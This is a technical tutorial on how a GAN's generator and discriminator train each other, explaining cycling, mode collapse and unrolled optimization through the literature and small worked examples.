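# Generator and Discriminator as Two Co-Learners: Cycling, Mode Collapse and Unrolled Optimization in GANs

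## How a generator and a discriminator train each other

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is two neural networks that learn at the same time, each from what the other does. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images, meant to pass for real data. The discriminator receives both real data and the generator's samples, and estimates the probability that each item is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police, in which each side's progress forces the other to improve until nobody can tell the fakes from genuine notes.

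A GAN uses a network, the discriminator, to judge samples because a network's judgement has a derivative, which gives the direction in which to change a sample so that it looks more real. A person could also judge whether a generated picture seems real, but nobody can take the derivative of a human judgement, as Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders*. The judge could in principle be a fixed classifier, but in a GAN it keeps learning alongside the generator, partly from the generator's own output.

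### The objective and one round of training

Write G(z) for the sample that the generator makes from a noise vector z, and D(x) for the probability that the discriminator assigns to x being real. The generator's parameters are θ_G and the discriminator's are θ_D. One function keeps score for both:

f(θ_G, θ_D) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E_x is an average over real examples, and E_z is an average over noise samples. The discriminator adjusts θ_D to make f large, and the generator adjusts θ_G to make it small.

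Both terms are averages of logarithms of probabilities, so neither can rise above zero. The E_x term is near zero when the discriminator gives real examples a probability near 1 of being real, and it falls steeply as that probability approaches 0. The E_z term is near zero when the discriminator gives the generator's samples a probability near 0 of being real, and it falls as that probability rises. The generator can change only the E_z term, because the E_x term does not contain θ_G. The value of f is 0 if the discriminator classifies every input correctly with complete certainty, and log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.39, if it gives every input a probability of ½.

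In the procedure of Goodfellow and colleagues, a round of training with batches of m items and a step size η runs as follows.

1. Draw m noise vectors, turn them into samples with the generator, and draw m examples from the real data.
2. Label the real examples 1 and the generated ones 0, and move the discriminator one step up the gradient: θ_D ← θ_D + η ∂f/∂θ_D.
3. Draw m fresh noise vectors, generate samples from them, and score these with the discriminator as it now stands.
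4. Move the generator one step down the gradient: θ_G ← θ_G − η ∂f/∂θ_G. The calculation passes backwards through the discriminator to reach the generator's parameters, but leaves θ_D where it is.

The procedure allows several discriminator steps per round, but the 2014 experiments used one, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion every round would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting. Implementations also differ in timing. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes updating both networks simultaneously, one step each, and reports that this had worked best in the author's experience up to then.

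### Where the contest should end

Suppose the generator stands still and the discriminator may take any form it likes. Let p_data(x) be the density of real data at a point x and p_G(x) the density of the generator's samples there. The point x then contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)) to f. Any expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks at y = a/(a + b), so the optimal discriminator is

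D∗(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

Where real data are three times as dense as generated samples, for example, an optimal discriminator outputs ¾. Its output therefore shows exactly where the generator produces too many samples and where it produces too few.

Substituting D∗ into f gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. That divergence measures how far each distribution lies from an even mixture of the two. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So the lowest value the generator can reach against an optimal discriminator is −log 4, which requires reproducing the data distribution. D∗ is then ½ everywhere, meaning that each item is equally likely to be real or generated.

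The result describes the endpoint of training and rests on strong assumptions. The proof assumes that the generator can produce any distribution. The accompanying convergence argument also assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, which the practical procedure avoids because it would take too much computation. Real networks take small steps in parameter space, where f lacks the convexity that the argument relies on, and Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that the guarantees do not apply there. The official GAN tutorial for the machine-learning library PyTorch likewise notes that models do not always reach the theoretical solution.

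### Two losses for the generator

With f as the shared score, the generator's loss is the negative of the discriminator's. This is the zero-sum loss, often called "minimax" in the literature. It gives the generator almost no gradient early in training, when the generator's samples are bad and the discriminator confidently rejects them. D(G(z)) is then close to 0, where the curve log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat.

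Goodfellow and colleagues already proposed a remedy in 2014, which is to have the generator minimise the non-saturating loss, −log D(G(z)), instead. The generator then raises the probability that the discriminator is wrong, rather than lowering the probability that it is right as under the zero-sum loss. Both losses push the generator in the same direction, but the sizes of their gradients differ. Let a be the discriminator's raw score for a sample, which a sigmoid function converts to the probability D. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D, while the slope of −log D is −(1 − D). For a sample that the discriminator rates at 0.01, the slopes have sizes 0.01 and 0.99, so the non-saturating loss gives a slope 99 times as large. At D = ½ the two are equal (own calculation).

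Practitioners prefer the non-saturating loss for this reason. In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) found that it was the default in implementations of the time and that even the experiments in the original 2014 work used it. They also objected, with some justification, that critics kept attributing to "standard GANs" a vanishing gradient that occurs only in the zero-sum version. One of their experiments placed the data on a line in a high-dimensional space and restricted the generator's output to another line, which training could move. If the two lines start out parallel, the distributions share no points, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is stuck at its maximum and provides no gradient to follow. The generator trained with the non-saturating loss still found the data. So although a successful GAN ends up minimising the divergence, this explains little about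 how training gets there.

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* calls the new generator loss a heuristic, with no theoretical motive beyond giving each player a strong gradient when it is losing. According to *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), the generator's gradients can become unstable under this loss, and one part of its objective draws the generated distribution towards the data while another pushes it away. Overtraining the discriminator can also still harm results. Fedus and colleagues got worse results with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10. Most importantly for what follows, the two players' losses are no longer exact opposites, so no single function f describes the game. Much of the theory concerns the zero-sum loss, while much of the practice uses the new one, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

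### Two routes from a sample back to the generator

The generator never receives the real data and learns about them only through the discriminator. This makes the discriminator something like a teacher as well as an adversary, a comparison that Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* also draws. The discriminator is still learning too, partly from the generator's samples. A generated sample therefore affects the generator both through the discriminator's feedback on it and by training the discriminator, which changes later feedback.

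The discriminator uses its current parameters to assign the generated sample a probability, D(G(z)), which enters the generator's loss. We call this the scoring route.

The generator's samples also affect the discriminator through its training. In the discriminator's step, they are training examples labeled 0. They help determine the update to θ_D, which changes the scores of everything the generator makes afterwards. We call this the training route.

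The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose the data come in two kinds, A and B, in equal shares, and the discriminator learns only one raw score for each kind. It rates A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. Based on these ratings alone, the generator should make more of A. If it makes A nine times out of ten, one discriminator step with η = 1 lowers A's rating to about 0.52 and raises B's to about 0.55, making A the worse choice. If the generator had kept to an even split, the same step would have left A ahead, at about 0.58 to B's 0.50 (own calculation, with invented starting values). The generator's own output caused the reversal, which could not have been predicted from the original ratings alone.

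This matters most for the variety of the generator's samples. In the standard set-up, the discriminator scores each sample separately, so if a thousand noise vectors all produce the same convincing image, every copy scores well. The repetition lowers the generator's scores only later, after the discriminator has trained on those copies with the label 0.

### Which of the two routes earns credit

Standard training takes only the scoring route into account, and the reason lies in how the derivatives are taken. Let θ_D′ be the discriminator's parameters after its step:

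θ_D′ = θ_D + η ∂f(θ_G, θ_D)/∂θ_D

The right-hand side contains θ_G, because the generator's samples were among the training examples. A different generator would have produced a different θ_D′. The full effect of θ_G on the generator's loss f(θ_G, θ_D′) therefore has two parts:

df/dθ_G = ∂f/∂θ_G + (∂f/∂θ_D′)(dθ_D′/dθ_G)

The term ∂f/∂θ_G, the scoring route, measures how the discriminator's scores for the samples would change if the discriminator stayed fixed. The product, the training route, measures the effect of the change through the discriminator's update. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) observe in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that standard GAN training uses only ∂f/∂θ_G. Running more discriminator steps before each generator step gives the generator a better-trained discriminator, but the generator's update still treats it as fixed.

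In machine-learning software, leaving out a dependence in this way is called a stop-gradient. It keeps a quantity's value but treats it as a constant when derivatives are taken, even though it depends on the parameters in question. TensorFlow's *stop gradient* page describes this as pretending that the value was a constant. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) writes the operation as ⊥ and gives its PyTorch name as "detach". In this notation, the standard generator minimises f(θ_G, ⊥θ_D′), which treats dθ_D′/dθ_G as zero.

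GAN code often includes a visible stop-gradient. A question on PyTorch's forum, *Why detach needs to be called to avoid parameter updates on Generator?*, quotes example code that detaches the generated samples before the discriminator's step, and asks whether this makes any difference, given that the step changes only the discriminator. The call mainly saves computation, and it does not affect the outcome of training as long as the program clears the generator's gradients before the generator's own turn. Even without the call, the generator's gradient leaves out how its samples changed the discriminator through training, because the optimiser overwrites θ_D with new numbers and keeps no record of the samples that helped to produce them. This has the same effect as a stop-gradient, without the programmer having to write one.

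### Naive learners and shaping

A naive learner follows its own gradient and treats the other learner's parameters as fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for reinforcement learners, systems that learn from rewards, when each treats the others as a static part of its environment. Both halves of a standard GAN are naive learners in this sense, because each updates as if the other's parameters were fixed. But they are also co-learners, since they train at the same time and each one's training depends on the other's outputs. The paper calls the other learner an "opponent", but uses the word to include games that are not zero-sum, where the two sides may share interests.

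A naive learner still influences its co-learner. In the example above, the generator changed the discriminator's scores, but its gradient had no term for this effect. A learner shapes its co-learner when it adjusts its own parameters partly for the effect they will have on the co-learner's next update. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) describes shaping as moving towards regions of parameter space where the other player's gradient points in a direction that benefits the learner. To do this, the learner must predict the other player's next update and account for how its own choice changes that update.

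Foerster and colleagues brought shaping to reinforcement learning in 2017 and named a GAN method by Metz and colleagues as a similar idea. That method, unrolled optimization, simulates future discriminator updates and differentiates the generator's loss through them, which restores the product term left out above.

In a zero-sum game, whatever the generator gains by steering the discriminator's learning, the discriminator loses. But the person training the pair wants samples that match the data, not a win for either network, and a discriminator that learns badly gives the generator poor information about the data. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether it would help to add the missing part of the generator's gradient, which is its effect on what the discriminator learns next. How does adding it change the pair's behavior and the samples?

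## Why the pair cycles and why the generator collapses

Cycling and mode collapse are common failures in standard GAN training. In cycling, the generator and the discriminator keep reacting to each other and never settle. In mode collapse, the generator produces only one or a few of the kinds of sample in the data. These kinds are called modes because each corresponds to a peak in the density of the data. For example, the images of a single digit form a mode in a collection of handwritten digits.

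Cycling and mode collapse can each occur without the other. A pair can cycle even when every real example is the same and the generator therefore has no variety to lose. A generator can also settle permanently on a few kinds of sample. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, cite an earlier demonstration that a GAN with a separate learning rate for each network can converge to a collapsed state. The two failures often appear together in practice, but their causes are easier to understand separately.

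### A game that never settles

Suppose the generator controls a single number x, the discriminator controls a single number y, and f = xy. The generator changes x to lower f, and the discriminator changes y to raise it. The only fixed point, where both gradients are zero, is x = y = 0.

If the players start at x = 1 and y = 0, the discriminator raises y because x is positive. The generator's gradient is y, so the generator lowers x as long as y is positive, even after x has passed zero. Once x is negative, the discriminator lowers y, and the same sequence follows with the signs reversed. At every moment each player improves its score against the other's current choice, yet the pair gets no closer to the solution. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* sets this game as an exercise and shows that, with infinitely small steps, the pair circles the fixed point.

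Real training takes steps of finite size, and then it matters who moves when. If both players move at once, the updates are

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx

and the squared distance from the fixed point becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1 the distance grows by about half a percent per step, or by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps. The pair drifts outwards because each step follows the tangent of the circle, which leads outside it. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not stop it. A full turn takes about 63 steps at η = 0.1 and adds 37% to the distance, while at η = 0.01 it takes about 628 steps and adds 3% (own calculation).

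When the players alternate, with the discriminator moving first and the generator responding to the new y, the quantity x² + y² + ηxy stays the same from round to round. For η below 2, this keeps the pair on an ellipse around the fixed point. At η = 0.1, the furthest point of the ellipse is about 5% further from the fixed point than the nearest (own calculation). Alternating steps therefore stop the pair from diverging, but they don't make it converge to the fixed point.

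### The same circle in a small GAN

The game f = xy contains no data and no samples, but Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a GAN that behaves in almost the same way. In their Dirac-GAN, every real example is the number 0, and the generator outputs a single number, θ_G, whatever the noise. The discriminator gives an input x the raw score θ_D · x. The objective becomes

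f(θ_G, θ_D) = −log 2 − log(1 + exp(θ_G θ_D))

and depends only on the product of the two parameters, as xy does. At the fixed point both parameters are 0. The generator then outputs the real value, and the discriminator gives every input a probability of ½.

With infinitely small steps, θ_G² + θ_D² never changes, so the pair again moves in a circle. If the generator's output lies to the right of 0, the discriminator learns to give lower scores further to the right, and this slope pushes the output left. The slope keeps getting steeper until the output reaches the data at 0, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator begins to reverse its slope only after that.

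Even starting the generator on the data does not help. If it outputs exactly 0, real and generated inputs both score 0 whatever the discriminator's slope, so no gradient flattens the slope. Any nonzero slope will then push the generator away from the data.

Mescheder and colleagues prove that with finite simultaneous steps, the distance from the fixed point grows at every step, whatever the starting point or step size. With alternating steps, they observed stable cycles and no sign of convergence. With the non-saturating loss and infinitely small steps, the pair does approach the fixed point, but the distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as long. Finite simultaneous steps still lead away from the fixed point once the pair is close to it.

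### When the pair does settle

Many GANs train successfully, so cycling is not inevitable. In *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) give conditions under which a pair that starts close enough to a fixed point converges to it at an exponential rate. They assume that both networks take small steps simultaneously, and they do not require the discriminator to reach its optimum in every round.

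1. At the fixed point, the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator gives all real data a raw score of 0, which means a probability of ½.
2. The function that converts raw scores into the objective curves strictly downwards at 0. The logarithms of the original GAN satisfy this.
3. Any small change to the discriminator either changes its scores on the data or leads to another fixed point. Any small change to the generator either gives the discriminator something to correct or leaves the generated distribution the same. The theorem requires these effects to appear in second derivatives.
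4. All generators near the fixed point place their samples in exactly the same region as the data.

If the discriminator is linear in its parameters, an alternative to condition 1 covers generators that cannot reproduce the data. The result holds for both generator losses because their relevant derivatives are the same at the fixed point.

What these conditions secure is damping. Reduce each network to one parameter again, and let x and y be the distances of the generator's and the discriminator's parameters from the fixed point. With infinitely small steps, the motion nearby is

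dx/dt = −py and dy/dt = px − qy

p measures how strongly each learner reacts to the other, and q measures how strongly the discriminator returns to neutral scores by itself. The pair circles if q is zero, and spirals or moves straight inwards if q is positive. The discriminator has this damping because the logarithms penalise confident mistakes. Where real and generated samples overlap, extreme scores are wrong about one or the other, so the discriminator does better with moderate ones. The generator has no damping of its own, because all generators score the same against a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere.

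The Wasserstein GAN, a variant from 2017, lacks this damping. It drops the logarithms, and its discriminator maximises the difference between the average raw scores of real and generated samples, subject to a limit on how steeply the scores may change. Nagarajan and Kolter compare the two versions on a small example. The data and the noise are both uniform between −1 and 1, the generator multiplies the noise by a number a, and the discriminator's raw score is wx². The solution is a = 1 and w = 0. In the Wasserstein version the objective is w(1 − a²)/3. This is linear in w, so q = 0, and near the solution the objective is close to a constant times w(a − 1), which has the same form as the game f = xy. Their plots show the pair orbiting the solution. The original GAN converges on the same example, and each turn brings the pair to about 39% of its previous distance from the solution (own calculation).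 The contrast applies when the Wasserstein GAN's discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per round. Mescheder and colleagues note that the Wasserstein GAN does converge if its discriminator reaches its optimum every round.

The Dirac-GAN keeps the logarithms, but its parameters still circle the fixed point because it breaks condition 4. Any change to θ_G moves the generator's only sample off the data. The cycling isn't damped either, because at the fixed point all the discriminator's inputs are 0, so no discriminator slope produces a confident mistake.

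Mescheder and colleagues argue that in real training, image data lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The discriminator can then slope steeply in directions that lead off the surface without making any mistake on the data. If the surface has a little thickness, there is some damping, but it is weak and training may need impractically small steps. In support of this account, they show that training the Dirac-GAN converges for small enough steps when they add random noise to both real and generated inputs, which spreads the inputs out and makes them overlap. This result does not establish how much of the instability in large GANs comes from the same mechanism. The paper that proves the stability theorem acknowledges that the theorem applies only close to a fixed point and does not show that such a point exists for a given pair of networks.

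### What finite steps add

The difference between simultaneous and alternating steps in f = xy has a counterpart in large networks. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, look for a continuous motion that follows the actual finite steps more closely than the ideal one does. For simultaneous steps of equal size under the zero-sum loss, the networks behave approximately as if they minimised these modified losses:

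generator: f + (η/4)‖∂f/∂θ_G‖² − (η/4)‖∂f/∂θ_D‖²

discriminator: −f + (η/4)‖∂f/∂θ_D‖² − (η/4)‖∂f/∂θ_G‖²

The terms with a plus sign push each network towards regions where its own gradient is small, which usually steadies training. The terms with a minus sign, which Rosca and colleagues call interaction terms, reward each network for making the other's gradient larger. This incentive comes only from the finite size of the steps, not from the design of the losses.

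In the game f = xy, the extra terms add an outward velocity of η/2 times the distance from the centre. Over one step, that distance grows by a factor of about 1 + η²/2, which matches √(1 + η²) for small η. If the discriminator moves first and the step sizes are equal, the interaction term in the generator's loss changes sign. The generator then pulls the pair inwards about as much as the discriminator pushes it outwards (own calculation), which is why alternating steps kept the pair on an ellipse.

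Rosca and colleagues tested the analysis on GANs with millions of parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With the zero-sum loss and plain gradient descent, simultaneous steps did much worse than alternating ones. A more accurate numerical method, which removes most of the drift, also did better than simultaneous steps. In the most direct test, they added terms to the losses that cancelled only the interaction terms. Simultaneous training then matched the best score of Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts its step sizes, although it needed more iterations and varied more between runs.

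These experiments support only limited conclusions about practice. Their main measure was the Inception Score, an automatic rating of generated images that, according to Metz and colleagues, captures quality reasonably well but not diversity. The experiments are therefore better evidence about instability than about collapse. Also, when Rosca and colleagues switched to the non-saturating loss, it made little difference whether the networks were updated simultaneously or in turn. That may be why Goodfellow could recommend simultaneous steps from experience, even though they are the worse choice in the zero-sum theory.

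### The best reply is a single point

Collapse has a different explanation, which starts with a naive generator improving against a fixed discriminator. The discriminator scores each sample separately, so the generator's average loss is lowest when it maps every noise vector to the one point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Metz and colleagues conclude that each generator update in standard training is a partial collapse towards a single point. This is true of both generator losses.

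Suppose the data consist of two points, A and B, in equal shares. If the generator puts a share s of its samples on A, the optimal discriminator assigns A the score 0.5/(0.5 + s) and B the score 0.5/(1.5 − s).

| Share of generated samples on A | Optimal score for A | Optimal score for B | Generator's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 1 | everything on B |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.67 | everything on B |
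| 51% | 0.495 | 0.505 | everything on B |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | any split |
| 0% | 1 | 0.33 | everything on A |

When all generated samples are on A, the discriminator scores A at ⅓, because an item at A is twice as likely to be generated as real. It scores B at 1, because only real items appear there. The generator then moves all its samples to B, the discriminator reverses its scores, and the generator moves back. Metz and colleagues compare this cycle to rock-paper-scissors, where learners that follow gradients with a fixed step size also fail to converge.

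The discriminator's scores are correct throughout this example. They always favour the point that the generator produces too rarely, so they push it towards the even split, but the generator moves too far. When 51% of its samples are at A, it should move one sample in a hundred to B, but its best reply is to move them all.

Smaller steps can make this example converge. If the generator adjusts s directly and the discriminator keeps a separate raw score for each point, simultaneous gradient steps make the pair spiral inwards near the even split when η is below 0.5 and outwards when it is above 0.5 (own calculation). All four stability conditions hold here because A and B both keep receiving generated samples.

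A neural network has no parameter that sets the share of its samples on A. It has to move samples through the space between A and B, following the discriminator's slope at their current positions. Thanh-Tung and Tran plotted these slopes for a GAN on two-dimensional data with several separate clusters. Once the generated samples had bunched together, the slopes at nearly all of them pointed the same way, so the samples moved as a group instead of spreading out. A collapsed generator has trouble recovering because its samples receive almost identical corrections.

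### Different ways to lose variety

People use "mode collapse" for several conditions that look different in the samples. A generator may drop modes, so that some kinds of real example never appear, as when an animal generator never produces cats. It may produce every kind but with too little variation within each, such as the same dog from several angles. Metz and colleagues describe this as collapse to a sub-manifold, meaning that the samples fill only a thin slice of the possibilities. The generator may also rotate through modes, producing one kind for a while and then switching to another.

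Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports that complete collapse, where every noise vector gives the same output, is rare, but partial collapse is common. Partial collapse often shows up as repeated colours or textures.

Cycling and collapse combine in rotation. The generator is collapsed at any given moment, but it keeps moving to new modes as the discriminator learns to reject its current samples. A generator that rotates through all ten digits will have produced each of them at some point in training, yet the finished model may draw only sevens. A single batch from that model would look the same if the other digits had been permanently dropped, so telling the two cases apart requires samples from several stages of training.

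Dropped modes are also easy to miss by eye. Metz and colleagues point out that a person cannot notice a missing mode if they look at fewer samples than there are modes in the data. Dropping modes can also make the samples look better, because the generator devotes all its capacity to the most typical kinds.

### Rival explanations of collapse

The tutorial rejects an early explanation that attributed mode collapse to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In theory, the original GAN minimises this divergence, which tolerates missing modes more than some other measures do. But GANs also collapse when they approximately minimise a divergence that heavily penalises missing modes, and generators often end up with fewer modes than even the Jensen–Shannon divergence would favour. Three other explanations are more useful.

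A discriminator with limited capacity can fail to detect a collapsed generator. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove that a discriminator with p parameters cannot reliably tell the full data distribution from a random sample of roughly p/ε² of its points, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the largest difference such a discriminator can detect between the two. A generator that only reproduced those points would therefore pass, and showing the discriminator more real data would not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

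*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) describes a test of this idea on image GANs that increased only the discriminator's size. Sample diversity grew almost in proportion to discriminator size and then levelled off. The paper calls this a crude first test and suggests that the levelling off may mean other features, such as the network's depth, also need to change.

The discriminator's design matters as well as its size. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) shows that a discriminator class of limited capacity can still rule out significant mode dropping if it is designed for the particular class of generators. Still, a low measured distance may reflect a weak discriminator rather than a good generator, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also stresses. It adds that theorems proving an equilibrium exists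 between restricted networks do not show that gradient training finds it, or that it covers every mode.

The discriminator's limited capacity explains why a GAN might not reach full diversity, but it is a less convincing explanation for severe collapse. The p/ε² points in the theorem are a random sample of the data, so they would include every common mode, and a generator restricted to them would still produce all ten digits. Limited capacity also can't explain the pursuit between A and B, because the discriminator was optimal throughout.

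Forgetting may also cause the cycling. The discriminator trains on real data and on the generator's current samples, but not on samples the generator made earlier. Thanh-Tung and Tran therefore treat the discriminator's training as a sequence of different tasks, in which learning one task can overwrite what it learned for the previous one. In their two-dimensional experiment, the discriminator at iteration 3,500 classified generated samples from iteration 3,000 as real. This meant it could guide the generator back to regions the generator had already left, and the generated samples circled the data indefinitely.

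Similar behaviour appeared on handwritten digits. Along a line through a real image in a random direction, a good discriminator should score the real image higher than the distorted versions on either side. Instead, the output fell steadily along the whole line at iteration 100,000 and rose steadily at iteration 200,000. All ten runs gave the same result. But the effect depends on the networks and the data. A convolutional GAN trained on celebrity faces suffered less and produced recognisable faces, while one trained on the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs did not converge.

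Plots like these show that forgetting accompanies collapse, but not which causes the other. Thanh-Tung and Tran think each makes the other worse, since a discriminator facing tightly bunched samples can reject them without learning much about the real data. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) provides better evidence that forgetting plays a causal role, because it changed the training itself. Methods that help the discriminator retain old tasks improved the generated output on two image datasets and one caption dataset.

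But some of what looks like forgetting is correct behaviour. In the two-point example, the discriminator raises its score for A from ⅓ to 1 when the generator stops producing A. This is the right score, because every remaining sample at A is real. A discriminator that perfectly remembered old samples would keep the score for A lower, which might well slow the cycling, but it would no longer be optimizing the GAN objective. Forgetting is a fault when the discriminator starts to accept old generated samples that were unlike any real data.

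The tutorial's own explanation for mode collapse is the order of minimising and maximising. A GAN should find the generator that does best after the discriminator has responded to it, which is the solution of min over G of max over D. If the order is reversed, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator and can do no better than to put every sample on the point with the highest score. Simultaneous gradient descent does not clearly favour either order. Goodfellow suggests that people use it hoping for the min-max solution, but often get something more like the reverse.

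This comes closest to explaining the two-point example, though the order changes which splits are best for the generator, not the final score. If the generator can choose any split, f is −log 4, or about −1.39, in both orders. But when the discriminator commits first, its best choice is to score both points at ½, and the generator then does equally well with every split, including everything on A. The even split is the generator's uniquely best choice only when the discriminator responds second (own calculation).

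Collapse therefore raises f only after the discriminator responds. At the even split, both scores are ½ and f is −1.39. Moving all generated samples to A leaves f unchanged while the discriminator stays fixed. After the discriminator responds with scores of ⅓ and 1, f rises to about −0.95, which is worse for the generator (own calculation). If the generator's gradient is computed with the discriminator held fixed, it does not reflect this rise.

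## Unrolled optimization, step by step

A naive generator's gradient doesn't account for the effect of collapse on its loss, because the loss rises only after the discriminator has adapted. Unrolled optimization, which Metz and colleagues applied to GANs in 2016, evaluates the generator's loss after simulating that adaptation. Before each generator update, the program trains a copy of the discriminator for a few steps and uses this copy to score the generator's samples. It then differentiates through the copy's training, so the gradient also reflects how changing the generator would change the trained discriminator.

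### One round of training

Write θ_D^(k) for the copy's parameters after k simulated steps. With K simulated steps in total, a round runs as follows.

1. Copy the discriminator's current parameters: θ_D^(0) = θ_D.
2. Train the copy for K steps against the current generator: θ_D^(k+1) = θ_D^(k) + η ∂f(θ_G, θ_D^(k))/∂θ_D^(k).
3. Evaluate f at θ_G and θ_D^(K).
4. Backpropagate from this value through all K steps to θ_G, and move the generator one step down the resulting gradient.
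5. Discard the copy.
6. Update the real discriminator by one ordinary step: θ_D ← θ_D + η ∂f(θ_G, θ_D)/∂θ_D.

The generator therefore minimises

f_K(θ_G, θ_D) = f(θ_G, θ_D^(K)(θ_G, θ_D))

where θ_D^(K)(θ_G, θ_D) stands for the parameters that the copy reaches if it starts from θ_D and trains against θ_G. At K = 0 there is no simulation, and f_K is the standard objective f. As K grows, the copy approaches a local optimum, and f_K approaches the loss in the min-max problem, where the discriminator responds fully to each generator. Metz and colleagues call this the true generator objective. Computing it exactly for every update would take far too long, so K sets a compromise between the two extremes.

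Metz and colleagues leave the discriminator's own update unchanged for two reasons. First, the maximisation over θ_D sits inside the minimisation over θ_G, which justifies simulating the discriminator when training the generator but not the reverse. Second, the discriminator overpowers the generator more often than the other way round, so giving the generator extra information may balance the pair. They suggest unrolling the generator for the discriminator, or simulating alternating updates of both, as possible extensions.

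The simulation shows how the discriminator would respond if the generator stopped changing. For K above 1, this differs from what happens in training, because the copy takes K steps against a fixed generator, while the real discriminator takes only one before the generator changes again.

In the earlier example with two data points, A and B, a short simulation is enough to remove the generator's incentive to collapse. Suppose the discriminator rates A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. If these ratings stay fixed, f is −1.52 with every generated sample on A and −1.41 with an even split, so the generator, which minimizes f, does better by collapsing. After the discriminator responds fully, f is −0.955 for collapse and −1.386 for the even split, so the even split is better. If the discriminator keeps a separate raw score for each point, one simulated step with η = 1 is enough to reverse the order, giving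 −1.33 for collapse and −1.40 for the even split. With η = 0.1, the reversal takes seven steps (own calculation). How far ahead a simulation reaches therefore depends on the step size as well as on K.

In *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) give a reason to treat a limited response as the target rather than as an approximation to a full one. Full maximisation is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known, and a real opponent with a limited computing budget will not achieve it. In their framework, the minimising player plays against the procedure the opponent actually runs, such as several steps of stochastic gradient ascent. They prove that their algorithm makes steady progress, which rules out cycling, and finds a suitable kind of stationary point in a polynomial number of iterations. The guarantee does not automatically extend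 to unrolled GANs, because θ_D changes between rounds and the generator therefore descends a slightly different function each time.

### The two terms of the gradient

θ_G appears twice in f_K, once directly and once through the copy's training. The chain rule gives a term for each:

df_K/dθ_G = ∂f(θ_G, θ_D^(K))/∂θ_G + (∂f(θ_G, θ_D^(K))/∂θ_D^(K)) (dθ_D^(K)/dθ_G)

The first, the anticipation term, measures how f changes when the generator's samples change and the simulated discriminator stays fixed. Standard training evaluates the same derivative at the discriminator's current parameters instead of those predicted by unrolling.

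The second is the shaping term. Its right-hand factor, dθ_D^(K)/dθ_G, measures how the copy's final parameters would differ if it had trained against a slightly different generator. The left-hand factor converts that difference into a change in f. Metz and colleagues expect this term to discourage collapse because it makes the generator's gradient reflect how much the discriminator's response would raise the generator's loss.

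Taking K real discriminator steps before each generator step supplies only the anticipation term, because the generator's update still holds the discriminator fixed. With the same batches, the real discriminator reaches the same θ_D^(K) as the unrolled copy would, and the generator then computes ∂f/∂θ_G there. This method also advances the real discriminator by K steps, while unrolling advances it by only one.

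### Why the shaping term vanishes

The shaping term shrinks to zero as the copy approaches its optimum, because ∂f/∂θ_D is zero at a maximum of f over θ_D. A small change in the generator may still move the optimum, but to first order the move has no effect on f. More generally, Danskin's theorem (1967) states that if the maximum is attained at a single point, the derivative of max over θ_D of f(θ_G, θ_D) with respect to θ_G is ∂f/∂θ_G evaluated at that point.

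Metz and colleagues point out that unrolling therefore gives the same gradient as standard training when K = 0, and also as K goes to infinity if the standard method trains its discriminator to the optimum before every generator update. At intermediate values of K, the generator can gain from its influence on the discriminator's learning because the discriminator is still adapting to the generator.

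A small game shows the whole progression. Take f = xy − y²/2, where the generator controls x and the discriminator controls y. This is the circling game f = xy with a penalty on large y, so the discriminator now has an optimum, y = x. After a full response the generator's loss is x²/2, whose gradient at x = 1 is 1. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1, unrolling gives these values (own calculation):

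| Simulated steps K | Anticipation term | Shaping term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The shaping term peaks at seven steps and then shrinks. The sum of the two terms approaches the full-response gradient faster than the anticipation term alone. In this game, the sum after K steps equals the anticipation term after 2K steps.

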